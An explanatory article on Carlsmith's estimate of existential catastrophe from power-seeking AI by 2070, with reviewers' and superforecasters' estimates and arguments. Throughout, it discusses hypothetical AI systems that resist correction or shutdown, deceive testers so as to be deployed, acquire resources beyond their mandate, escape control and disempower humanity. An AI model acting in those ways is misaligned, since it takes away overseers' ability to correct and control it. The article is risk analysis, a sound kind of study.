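# Joe Carlsmith's estimate of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and what reviewers and superforecasters estimated

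## The six premises and how they give 5 percent

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) examines the possibility that AI systems will take power from humanity against its wishes and keep it. Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on the risks of advanced AI. He divided the argument into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to reach about 5% for an existential catastrophe from such a takeover by 2070. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. This includes extinction, but also events that people could survive.

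The report was part of Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations project. Carlsmith announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), where he asked for feedback and described the views as rough, unstable, and his own rather than the organisation's. He put numbers on the premises mainly so that people who disagreed with the total could say where they disagreed. He later announced an abridgement less than half as long in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. The abridgement was for *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press collection.

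Carlsmith's 5% covers only catastrophes from misaligned AI systems that seek power, meaning systems that would resist correction or go after money, computing power or influence that nobody meant them to have. He uses "misaligned" for unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with a system's objectives. An AI system that loses money trading shares because it misjudged a price is not misaligned in this sense, since it was pursuing the objective its designers wanted. A system can also be misaligned without seeking power. Carlsmith imagines one that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, supplies only one of two towns. People suffer, but the system does nothing to stop engineers from correcting it. The estimate excludes any catastrophe from misaligned AI of this kind, as well as misuse, in which people use AI to seize power for themselves. When a forum reader objected that a small,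 power-hungry group with obedient AI could do most of the same things, Carlsmith replied that this worried him too and that he was leaving it for another time.

### APS systems and why they might seek power

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties, whose initials give Carlsmith's term for them, APS systems:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or military, business and political strategy.
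- Agentic planning: it has objectives, and it uses a model of how the world works to choose and carry out plans that advance them.
- Strategic awareness: its model is broad and accurate enough to show what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and their surroundings.

A strategically aware system could predict the effects of gaining more computing power, or of trying to stop people from switching it off, about as well as a human could, and would use those predictions in its plans. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans ahead but isn't strategically aware, because it models only the board. A language model that writes a business plan on request counts as a planner only if it writes the plan to advance an objective of its own. The capability requirement is lower than "human-level AI" or "superintelligence". A system that excels at hacking and little else could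 meet it, as could a group of smaller programs that plan only in combination. Carlsmith deliberately set the requirement low, and warned that some systems that meet it might pose little threat.

Such a system could seek power even if nobody gave it that goal. Suppose its objective differs somewhat from what its designers intended, and it compares plans by how well they serve that objective. Its model of the world shows that most plans go better with more money and computing power and no interruptions, so it will tend to choose plans that secure those things. Writers on AI risk call this tendency instrumental convergence. Carlsmith's small-scale example is an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned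 to take over the blocks and ramps because control of them decided who won.

Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical generalisation that could have exceptions. For example, trainers will penalise any grab for power that they see, which might produce a system that never considers such plans. He doubts that this is easy to arrange, since the system would have to keep passing over an option that is useful according to its own model. Another objection is that most people are not especially power-hungry. He replies that most people have little to gain by trying. Few set out to found a billion-dollar company, but nearly anyone would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. He still lists instrumental convergence among the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* argues that mathematical theorems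 about power-seeking agents fail to establish the version of instrumental convergence that the argument needs. Carlsmith cites work of that kind, but his own case rests on the informal reasoning.

### The premises in order

Carlsmith gives each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. Only because of that assumption can he multiply them:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

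Thorstad restates the premises as unconditional claims, which suits a discussion of whether each is true. But a reader who assigns probabilities to them in that form cannot simply multiply the results, because the premises depend on one another. For example, trillion-dollar failures are far more likely if alignment has proved hard.

A system is "practically PS-aligned" (PS stands for "power-seeking") if it would not seek power in misaligned ways on any input it would actually receive once deployed.

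| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Practically PS-aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
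| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith spends little space on timelines. His 65% is a personal forecast that draws on earlier Open Philanthropy studies and on expert opinion as of April 2021. A model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which starts from the computing power of the human brain and extrapolates trends in machine learning, gave more than 65% for "transformative" AI by 2070. Forecasters on the public site Metaculus gave 54% for machines matching human intelligence by 2040. In a 2017 survey, the median expert gave above 30% or above 50%, depending on how the question was put, for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066, but only 3% or 10% for the full automation of labour by the same year. Carlsmith could imagine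 going somewhat below 65%, but anything under 10% struck him as oddly confident.

Carlsmith gives the premise about incentives 80%, mainly because he expects APS systems to be useful. Running a company, a laboratory or a military campaign seems to require planning based on a broad understanding of the world, and people will want to automate all of these. He uses "incentives" broadly. If people want tables and the cheapest wood is flammable, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if every buyer would prefer a fireproof one. Similarly, developers might end up with APS systems because these are the cheapest to train, or because the properties emerge unplanned in any sufficiently sophisticated system. The remaining 20% reflects the chance that specialised programs, or combinations of them that do not amount to a planner, will do nearly all the work. Carlsmith thinks people have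 often been wrong to predict that a machine will need an ability because humans use it for the same task. His example is self-driving cars, which work with little understanding of their surroundings.

The alignment premise compares two engineering problems, and the 40% reflects Carlsmith's doubt about both. Some of the difficulty arises because designers reward proxies they can measure, and a system may find a way to score well that they did not want. An AI rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Even a perfect measure would not remove the problem, because training selects for behaviour and does not determine the underlying objective. If a green arrow marks the exit of every maze in training, the system may learn to look for green arrows, and will later follow one away from the exit. Designers also understand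 little of how trained systems work inside. A system that already has long-term goals of its own has a reason to behave well under testing, since good behaviour gets it deployed.

For these reasons Carlsmith expects *full* PS-alignment, meaning no misaligned power-seeking on any physically possible input, to be very difficult. Practical alignment requires less. Designers can narrow what a system can do, give it short-term goals, monitor it and limit the situations it meets. Strong selection in training against visible power-seeking may also help a lot. A misaligned system must also look good enough to deploy, and ordinary testing should expose many that do not. Successful deception would defeat the tests, but he considers it a fairly specific behaviour, because the system must care about deployment, stand to gain enough from it, and escape detection by people looking for such deception. He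 could not say how common that would be.

Carlsmith's probability rises again, to 65%, for high-impact failures, because he is now assuming that misaligned systems that are tempting to use are easier to build than aligned ones. He compares them with engineered chimpanzees, cleverer than people, that will design vaccines and win elections in exchange for food and entertainment. Even if everyone knew that the chimpanzees would seize power given the opportunity, someone would use them during a pandemic or an arms race, and those who refused would fall behind. He thinks that if there are many developers, some more cautious than others, some will take the risk. The threshold for high impact is $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the total may come from many separate incidents. His estimate is not higher because he expects smaller failures to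 come first as warnings, the systems may have limited abilities or short planning horizons, and almost everyone concerned has strong reasons to avoid a mistake of that size. He doubts that warnings will be enough, partly because emissions continued after a scientific consensus on climate change began to form in the 1980s.

Carlsmith goes back down to 40% for the premise that humans would lose control of the world, since AI failures could cause a trillion dollars of damage without going that far. A power-seeking system needs computing power, money, human or robotic labour, and secrecy or allies, and defenders will have AI of their own. People have also held back from dangerous or troubling technologies before, as when accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in some countries and ethical objections stopped human cloning. But a world that has already suffered AI failures on this scale has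 not solved the underlying problem, cautious developers who pay for safety may lose ground to reckless ones, and very rapid progress could leave no time to react. The premise also does not require one AI to dominate. Many rival systems could together push humans aside, much as humans have done to chimpanzees without any single person ruling the earth. The argument for this premise is thin given how much the estimate depends on it. A commenter under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained that Carlsmith had not argued enough for it, and he broadly agreed.

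Carlsmith gives 95% to the claim that an AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe, though he says he has not thought about it very much. The remaining 5% leaves room for AI systems that would create something valuable after taking over, perhaps because they are conscious and content, or because their goals partly match human ones. He rejects the idea that intelligent agents will converge on good goals simply because those goals are right. He adds that sharing power with AI might one day be the right course, but his premise concerns a transfer of power that people did not choose.

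### How firm the 5 percent is

The product is 5.1%, and the two premises at 40% lower it the most. If both were 80%, the product would be about 20%. Raising the last premise from 95% to 100% would add less than a third of a percentage point.

Carlsmith regards the product as a lower bound, even for this one kind of catastrophe. It leaves out cases in which a misaligned system escapes from a laboratory without anyone choosing to deploy it, someone builds one out of curiosity, or a system that falls short of the APS definition does the damage. He would add "a percentage point or two" for these, an adjustment he calls especially unprincipled. In the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* discussion, he doubted that they made up more than about half of the risk. If they did make up half, the total would be about 10%, so adding only a point or two is a substantive judgement.

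Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises are also uncertain. When he entered low and high estimates, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. (The draft footnote he quoted on the forum in 2021 had 0.1% at the low end.) His central figure moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He told forum readers that he was open to 5% being too low or too high.

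Splitting a claim into many steps may bias the answer downwards, which critics call the multiple-stage fallacy, so Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises. He gave a 65% chance that APS systems become feasible, 35% that alignment is much harder than building attractive but misaligned systems, and 20% that deployed systems then disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale. The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%. He had deliberately made his numbers consistent across versions and was by then used to thinking in terms of six premises, so the agreement is weak evidence that the six-premise estimate avoids this bias.

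Carlsmith has two further doubts about his own position, and both point towards a lower number. The scenario seems to him "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that forecasts of this type usually turn out wrong. He also discusses the subject mostly with friends and colleagues who, like him, are heavily selected for being worried about it. He tried to allow for both doubts in his probabilities, but gave no calculation of how much they lowered them.

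### The revision to above 10 percent

In March 2022 Carlsmith summarised the report in a lecture for Harvard Effective Altruism. Two months later he wrote in a note added to the report that his estimate had risen to above 10%. He gave no upper limit and no new values for the premises.

Arithmetic narrows down what could have changed, though this is not Carlsmith's own explanation. If he had become certain that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and that there would be strong incentives to build them, and had left the other four premises as they were, the product would be 40% × 65% × 40% × 95%, or 9.9%. It would pass 10% only with his extra point or two for other scenarios. Changes to the later premises alone could also be enough. Raising both of the 40% premises to 56%, with the other premises unchanged, gives 10.1%.

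Carlsmith explained in 2023 that he made the change mainly because of the risk his numbers implied if APS systems become feasible by 2070, rather than because of dates. Dividing 5.1% by 65% gives a 7.9% probability of catastrophe by 2070 in that case. He was therefore committed to being about 92% confident that humanity would avoid catastrophe even if people could build machines better than themselves at science, strategy and persuasion. When he imagined facing such machines, he expected to be much more frightened than that.

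This is a forecast of his own future reaction, and it adds no new argument for any premise. Carlsmith recognized that such a reaction can be a poor guide to risk. A person with a phobia of flying knows that the plane will seem more dangerous once aboard, but should not raise their estimate of a crash for that reason. He chose to trust his later self anyway because it would have far more evidence. He also checked the revision against the rule that someone with coherent beliefs should never think it more than 50% likely that one of their probabilities will later double. His estimate had more than doubled soon after publication. He allowed that enough alarming evidence might have arrived in the meantime, but he was also ready to say that the first number had been wrong.

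If his 65% for timelines had not changed, a total above 10% would put the risk, given APS systems, above 15%, about twice what the original premises gave. The increase would have to come from incentives, alignment, the two stages of failure, or scenarios outside the six premises. He did not say how he would divide it among them.

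## What the twelve published reviewers estimated

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review Carlsmith's report and published twelve of the reviews. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote one but declined to make it public. Open Philanthropy approached a few reviewers because it expected them to have well-developed views more optimistic or more pessimistic than Carlsmith's, and a few others to learn how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. It also told the Global Priorities Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University, that it would welcome reviews from people there. When a forum reader noted the lack of mainstream machine-learning researchers, Open Philanthropy answered that getting their reactions in particular had not been a priority. The reviewers' estimates therefore range widely partly because Open Philanthropy looked for disagreement,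 and the twelve are not a sample of any larger group.

Open Philanthropy's questionnaire asked for objections to each part of the report and a probability for each premise. Ben Garfinkel's and Leopold Aschenbrenner's (2021) completed copies, both titled *Alignment report reviewer questions*, include Carlsmith's replies. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI alignment, instead wrote an essay, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The other reviewers were Daniel Kokotajlo, Ben Levinstein, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad, David Wallace, and two who were anonymous: a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist.

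| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | >99% | 50% | none given | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
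| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
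| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | none given | 95% | none given | none given | 95% for the last three together | >77% |

Soares used Carlsmith's three-premise version, so his 95% for alignment difficulty assumes only that APS systems are feasible. The computer scientist may have misread the final premise, so that reviewer's total estimate is hard to interpret.

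The median of the twelve overall figures is about 2.75%, halfway between 2% and Tarsney's 3.5%. The ordinary average is about 17%, but Soares and Kokotajlo account for 70% of it, and the other ten reviewers average about 6%. The geometric mean, in which doubling a small estimate counts as much as doubling a large one, is about 1%, but would be above 2.5% without Thorstad. Because the estimates are so far apart, an average depends mostly on which people Open Philanthropy happened to include.

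Agreement with Carlsmith is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had seen his numbers. Aschenbrenner accepted three of them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was not one of the twelve, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he had assigned probabilities to the premises without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he then thought should be nearer 4%.

### Which premises divide the reviewers

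Reviewers who used the six premises gave probabilities from 0.1% to 80% for alignment difficulty and from far below 1% to 95% for disempowerment. Replacing only Carlsmith's values for these two premises with Thorstad's would lower the total from 5.1% to 0.00016%, while using Kokotajlo's would raise it to about 23%. The timelines premise affects the total less, since replacing only Carlsmith's 65% with the lowest or highest value in the table gives 0.8% or about 8%.

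Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both estimated a 2% total risk, but their estimates for individual premises differed widely. Wallace gave a 10% chance that APS systems become feasible by 2070, but a 95% chance of high-impact failures if alignment proves hard. The engineer gave a 90% chance of feasibility, but only a 10% chance of high-impact failures because he or she expected early warnings and feedback to prevent them.

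### The case for a lower estimate

Thorstad, a philosopher, gave by far the lowest estimate. He put the chance that alignment is much harder at 1 in 1,000. Even assuming that misaligned systems had done a trillion dollars of damage, he put the chance that humanity would permanently lose power at 1 in 200. He wanted more positive argument for instrumental convergence.

Thorstad later wrote a series of blog essays arguing that published estimates of many risks, including Carlsmith's, are exaggerated. His paper on power-seeking theorems covers two formal models, one by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares and one by Alexander Turner and colleagues, and sets out five challenges for such theorems. Gaps in the argument for instrumental convergence are a good reason to lower a probability of catastrophe, but they don't justify lowering it to 0.1%. That requires positive confidence that aligned systems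 will be about as easy to build as misaligned ones that are attractive to deploy.

Carlsmith has since accepted part of the criticism. He still thinks it reasonable to expect an APS system that is misaligned on some inputs to seek power on some inputs, but he acknowledges that it takes a further argument to show that it will do so on the inputs it actually receives. He also called his report "somewhat guilty" of neglecting how an AI system's motives are structured and what trade-offs it would face while its power was still limited.

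Garfinkel considered alignment difficulty the most important disagreement and gave it 15%. He accepted that for the vast majority of possible objectives, the best plan involves harmful ways of gaining power, but he doubted that this makes harmless systems hard to train. His example was a toy car that chooses whether to start its engine and then how fast to go. Starting the engine makes far more journeys possible, so it is the best choice for almost any objective defined over the car's path. Yet if a trainer penalises the car for starting, it will soon learn to stay still. Finer speed settings would add many more journeys without making the training harder.

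A more complex system might generalise badly from its training, or trainers might reward bad behaviour by mistake. Garfinkel thinks such errors would have to be enormous to produce a system that competently seizes power instead of a useful assistant. He expects clumsy power grabs and smaller acts of violence to come first, and trainers to notice and penalise them. He gives little weight to the comparison with human evolution, because violence often benefited our ancestors, whereas developers would almost never reward it. He is less confident about systems that plan using internal simulations people cannot interpret, since the clumsy stages might go unnoticed. He leaves open whether killing everyone is a realistic way for an AI system to fail.

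Carlsmith replied that training directly against power-seeking might work, and that this is one of his main reasons for optimism. He worries more about deceptive systems, because trainers would reward their scheming along with their good behaviour. It may also be hard to specify what to penalise. A system trained not to kill people might freeze them instead, and developers want some mild forms of power-seeking, such as learning useful information. Garfinkel's argument relies on trainers seeing the steps towards bad behaviour, so much of the disagreement is about how likely this kind of deception is.

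Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty but gave 20% for disempowerment. He sees society as a collection of misaligned agents that keep one another in check. In his example, other countries constrain China even though it has a huge population, the world's second largest military and probably a desire for power. A misaligned AI system would likewise face armies, cyber-defence programs and rival AI systems. Governments could intercept shipments of chips or bomb data centres. He also thinks societies are, if anything, too cautious about new technology. No country ran trials in 2020 that deliberately exposed volunteers to the coronavirus, though he thinks these could have brought vaccines forward by six months or more.

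He gave only 50% for the final premise because he expected people to fight any AI system with terrible goals and to let a system take over only if it was slightly misaligned. Such a system might maximise economic output and neglect opera. Carlsmith doubted that such a simple goal would stay harmless, because a system that pursued output to the extreme would probably break the current link between output and human welfare.

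On competition, Carlsmith repeated his comparison with chimpanzees, arguing that AI systems could hold one another in check and still leave humans powerless. He added that the systems would not need to conspire, because if nobody knows how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. He also noted that training uses the most computing power, so a finished system might need only a small share of the world's chips to be dangerous. Aschenbrenner's example is good evidence that rivals can contain a misaligned agent of roughly human ability, but much weaker evidence about a world in which the most capable agents are all misaligned and humans cannot keep up with them.

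### The case for a higher estimate

Soares expects alignment to take longer than the time between when the first team builds a sufficiently capable system and when somebody decides to deploy one, though he does not expect it to be extraordinarily difficult. He compares hoping that alignment will be easy to hoping that new code will have no bugs. He also expects people to respond incompetently. For example, developers might find a system drawing up plans to kill everyone, retrain it until their tests no longer reveal such plans, and carry on. They might also deploy a system they know is unsafe because a government already has a copy and is using it recklessly.

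Soares thought a system that escaped control could win quickly. He thought the main obstacle to building machines that could kill everyone at once was thinking well enough to design them, and that an AI system could hire people online to do the physical work. Carlsmith thought abilities might improve more gradually, as with aeroplanes, which at first flew only hundreds of feet. He expected years of work with systems advanced enough to provide useful evidence about alignment, and further delays from regulation, bureaucracy and fear of new technology. He also thought the head of a laboratory who saw an explicit plan to kill everyone would do much more than order retraining, though he was less sure how they would respond to subtler signs.

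Soares and Aschenbrenner both cite the pandemic, Soares as a case of incompetence and Aschenbrenner as a case of excessive caution, and it could have been both. Carlsmith told Soares that some kinds of incompetence, such as a severe overreaction to a small accident, might reduce the risk from AI. He thought they differed mainly because he gave more weight to favourable possibilities on many questions, including how hard alignment is, how fast AI improves and how well people respond. Soares was above 90% on several points where Carlsmith had substantial doubts, and together those doubts lowered Carlsmith's estimate.

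Kokotajlo put the probability of disempowerment at 95% once high-impact failures have occurred. Much of the optimism about correcting AI systems relies on warning shots, meaning smaller failures that alert people in time. Kokotajlo saw many ways suitable warnings might never come, and he doubted that governments and companies would respond adequately. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this view. He told Aschenbrenner that the range of ability in which a system could frighten the world into a moratorium but could not take power may be narrow.

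Lifland objected that the six premises lead readers to ask how likely it is that some AI system will take over. He would instead ask how likely humanity is to reach a stable state in which nobody will deploy a system that could. Reaching that state requires every developer, including those who start late, to hold back or succeed, so a high probability of failure seems less overconfident. Lifland gave a 30% probability that all six premises hold and 35–40% for any existential catastrophe caused by AI.

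Carlsmith answered that estimating the chance of a good future would also involve considering misuse and disasters unrelated to AI. He agreed that the stable state matters and that his report could have stressed it more. Lifland's point is weaker for a forecast that ends in 2070, because humanity could survive until then without having reached safety.

### Whether multiplying six probabilities biases the result

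Soares and Kokotajlo both suspected that Carlsmith's method led to the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give very high probabilities, and the effect grows with each multiplication. Someone who believes that each of six premises is 95% likely should arrive at 74%, but if they cautiously write 80% for each, they get 26%. They may also forget to fully assume that the earlier premises are true when they judge the later ones.

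Kokotajlo's six values multiply to about 44%, but he gave 65% overall. The questionnaire asked for the probability of catastrophe from scenarios in which all six premises hold, so the two numbers should match. Even if he had given 100% for each of the last three premises, the product would have been 52%. To reach 65%, he would also have had to raise at least one of his figures for the first three premises, which concern timelines, incentives and alignment, unless he was counting scenarios outside the argument.

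Carlsmith offered his three-premise version in answer to this objection, but added that a short argument can also mislead, because it may leave out steps that all have to hold. Comparing his estimate with Soares's tests the objection better than comparing his own two versions. Soares gave the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, so his total is about 17 times Carlsmith's with the same number of steps. Most of their disagreement must therefore come from their views about AI.

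A survey in Alex Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) gives a rough measure of the bias. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for probabilities on a version of Carlsmith's premises, without the 2070 limit and assuming that human-level AI is eventually invented. Their average answers multiply to 18.7%. Asked directly for the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, they gave 23.2% on average. For the 14 who described themselves as experts, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. The multiplied estimates were therefore about a fifth to a quarter lower than the direct ones, a small gap compared with the differences among the reviewers. However, the respondents gave both in the same survey and may have tried to make them agree.

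Bates's main argument, however, supports a lower estimate. People are very unsure about each premise, and when the probabilities are multiplied, high ones cannot make up for one that is very low. Four premises at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and a sixth at 100% leaves that unchanged. Bates applied a method to the survey that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed for estimating whether alien civilisations exist. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each premise, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%. Bates also used the method on the numbers from Carlsmith and his reviewers and again found far more low-risk results than high-risk ones.

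The calculation shows that a typical result can be much lower than the average, but the average is still the right number to use for a bet. If the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 40%, the probability of catastrophe is 20.5%, although the geometric mean of the two is about 6%. Bates conceded that readers might prefer the mean or the median for this purpose, and put more emphasis on finding out whether the actual world is high-risk or low-risk.

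Picking each answer separately also treats people's views on different premises as unrelated, so it combines one person's optimism with another's pessimism. But those of Carlsmith's reviewers who thought alignment would be hard mostly also thought humans would struggle to regain control. Nine reviewers gave a number for every premise. Multiplying their average values for the premises gives 5.6%, but the average of their individual products is 11.2%.

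## What the superforecasters estimated

Open Philanthropy also sought reviews of Carlsmith's report from "superforecasters", people who have predicted more accurately than others over many questions, mostly about events a few months or years away. It recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, for these reviews. The FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker, had started the project in 2022. Open Philanthropy took over the funding after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund.

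Twenty-one superforecasters, ten with expertise in AI and eleven without, read the report and made their forecasts alone, starting in August 2022. They filled in nearly the same questionnaire as the earlier reviewers, with a new question about whether multiplying their probabilities for the premises gave a different total from the one they would have given directly, a possible sign of the multiple-stage fallacy. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a shared platform, where twelve colleagues joined the forecasters and they could challenge one another and revise their numbers. After a final round of updates in spring 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

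| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters alone (2022) | Superforecasters, final (2023) | Carlsmith's running product | Running product of final medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% | 20.8% | 41.8% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
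| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall, as stated | 5% | 0.3% | 1% | | |

OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two sets of forecasts, which may explain some of the rise in the timelines figure. The twelve newcomers could also have moved the medians, so the table doesn't show how much the original reviewers changed their minds.

### Where they part from Carlsmith

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their final medians imply a 42% chance that by 2070 APS systems are feasible, there are strong incentives to build them, and aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to deploy. Carlsmith's numbers imply 21%. If the superforecasters had shared his views on the other three premises, their overall estimate would have been about 10%, twice his original estimate.

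The superforecasters' and Carlsmith's estimates are still close for trillion-dollar failures, at about 10% and 13.5%, but differ widely for disempowerment, at 0.5% and 5.4%. The superforecasters put the chance of disempowerment at 5% once misaligned AI had done a trillion dollars of damage, so they expected humanity to keep or regain control in 19 out of 20 such cases. Using that 5% in Carlsmith's calculation, with nothing else changed, lowers his total from 5.1% to 0.6%. Using only their figure for high-impact failures would lower it to 2%, and using only their figure for catastrophe would lower it to about 2.2%. Among the twelve earlier reviewers, only Thorstad and the anonymous computer scientist put the disempowerment premise below 5%.

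Individual forecasters were optimistic about different steps of the argument. One AI expert was certain that aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned ones, but gave high-impact failures a 0.001% chance. A non-expert was certain of both the difficulty and the failures, but gave disempowerment a 20% chance and put the overall risk of catastrophe at 12%.

In the first round, the experts' median estimate for alignment difficulty was 65%, compared with 40% for the non-experts. For high-impact failures, the medians were 13.5% for the experts and 40% for the non-experts. Both groups' median totals were well below 1%. The groups were small, so a few different members could have changed the medians a good deal, but the low totals clearly didn't come only from forecasters who knew little about AI.

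The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives some indication of why forecasters like these expect people to stay in control. It describes a separate project with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The "concerned" participants, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two groups disagreed partly about how well society would respond to dangers. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Such attention could prevent large failures or stop them from spreading, and Good Judgment's forecasters were more optimistic than Carlsmith about those stages. But the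 sceptics were a different group from Good Judgment's forecasters, and public attention does not by itself enable people to stop a capable system that resists.

The 40% for the final premise is more puzzling. Of the 20 superforecasters who estimated it in the first round, nine chose 95% or more and seven chose 20% or less. The AI experts' median was 20% and the non-experts' was 96.5%. A low figure means that if nearly all humans permanently lost power, the future would usually still keep most of its value. Someone could believe this for the reason Aschenbrenner gave, that people would let an AI system take over only if its goals were nearly right. Some of the low answers may instead come from misreading the question. One forecaster gave 0.1% for disempowerment and then 0.1% again for catastrophe, which looks more like a judgement that none of this will happen than an estimate of what would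 follow a takeover.

### Whether the numbers fit together

The final medians for the individual questions multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% that the group gave for the whole argument. This gap could arise without anyone making a mistake, because the median answer to each question can come from a different person, and the medians together may not match any one person's view.

Suppose there are only two premises. Anna gives them 20% and 90%, and Ben gives them 90% and 20%, so each gets an overall probability of 18%. Carla gives both premises 20% and gets 4%. The median for each premise is 20%, and these multiply to 4%, but the median overall probability is 18%. If Carla had given both premises 90%, the medians would have multiplied to 81%, and the median overall probability would still have been 18%.

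In the first round, the medians for the separate premises multiplied to about 0.9%, which was higher than the median total of 0.3%. Between the rounds, that product fell by three quarters while the median total roughly tripled, so the gap reversed. The total is the better guide to what the forecasters believed, since it was their direct answer to the question. But the final medians for the separate premises don't explain how the group arrived at 1%.

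A few forecasters contradicted themselves. One AI expert's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 0.4%, but the same person gave 15% for the whole argument. That total should be no higher than 10%, the probability the forecaster gave for catastrophe assuming the other five premises hold. The 15% matches the forecaster's answer for disempowerment. Another expert's probabilities multiply to less than 0.01%, but that expert gave a total of 5%, which also matches their answer for disempowerment. Both may have answered the later questions without assuming the earlier premises. A third forecaster, without AI expertise, gave the total as "20% or around 0%".

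These cases have little effect on the first-round median. Eighteen forecasters gave a single number for the overall probability, and for 15 of them it was within about a factor of two of the product of the probabilities they gave the premises. Leaving out the two experts lowers the median only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Using the median instead of the average matters more. A few people gave much higher numbers than the rest, which raises the average of the 18 totals to 2.6%, or 1.7% without the two experts. The average is arguably more relevant for someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, for the same reason as in Bates's calculation. It is about half of Carlsmith's 5% with the experts included, and about a third without them.

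### Carlsmith's reply

When the results came out in October 2023, Carlsmith wrote that he had moved his estimate somewhat, but not heavily, towards the superforecasters', though he gave no new number. The written arguments he had read so far had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to defer to numbers alone on long-term questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people consider the risk lower than he does.

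Carlsmith accepted that he should lower his estimate a little. If high numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, low numbers should make him less confident. The size of the change depends on how surprising the result was, and he thought he would have predicted estimates lower than his own. This only partly justifies a small revision, because expecting a lower number is different from expecting one as low as 1%, and by then his own estimate was above 10%.

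Something he raised himself weakens his point about the written arguments. Much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give considerations that both sides recognise. Good forecasters may be better at this weighing than other people without being able to explain it on paper. A review's estimate can therefore be informative even if its arguments are unconvincing.

Carlsmith was also reluctant to defer to the superforecasters on the final premise, since whether a takeover would be a catastrophe is largely an ethical question. That is reasonable, but using his estimate for that premise removes only a small part of the disagreement. Multiplying his 95% by the superforecasters' medians for the other five premises still gives only 0.5%.

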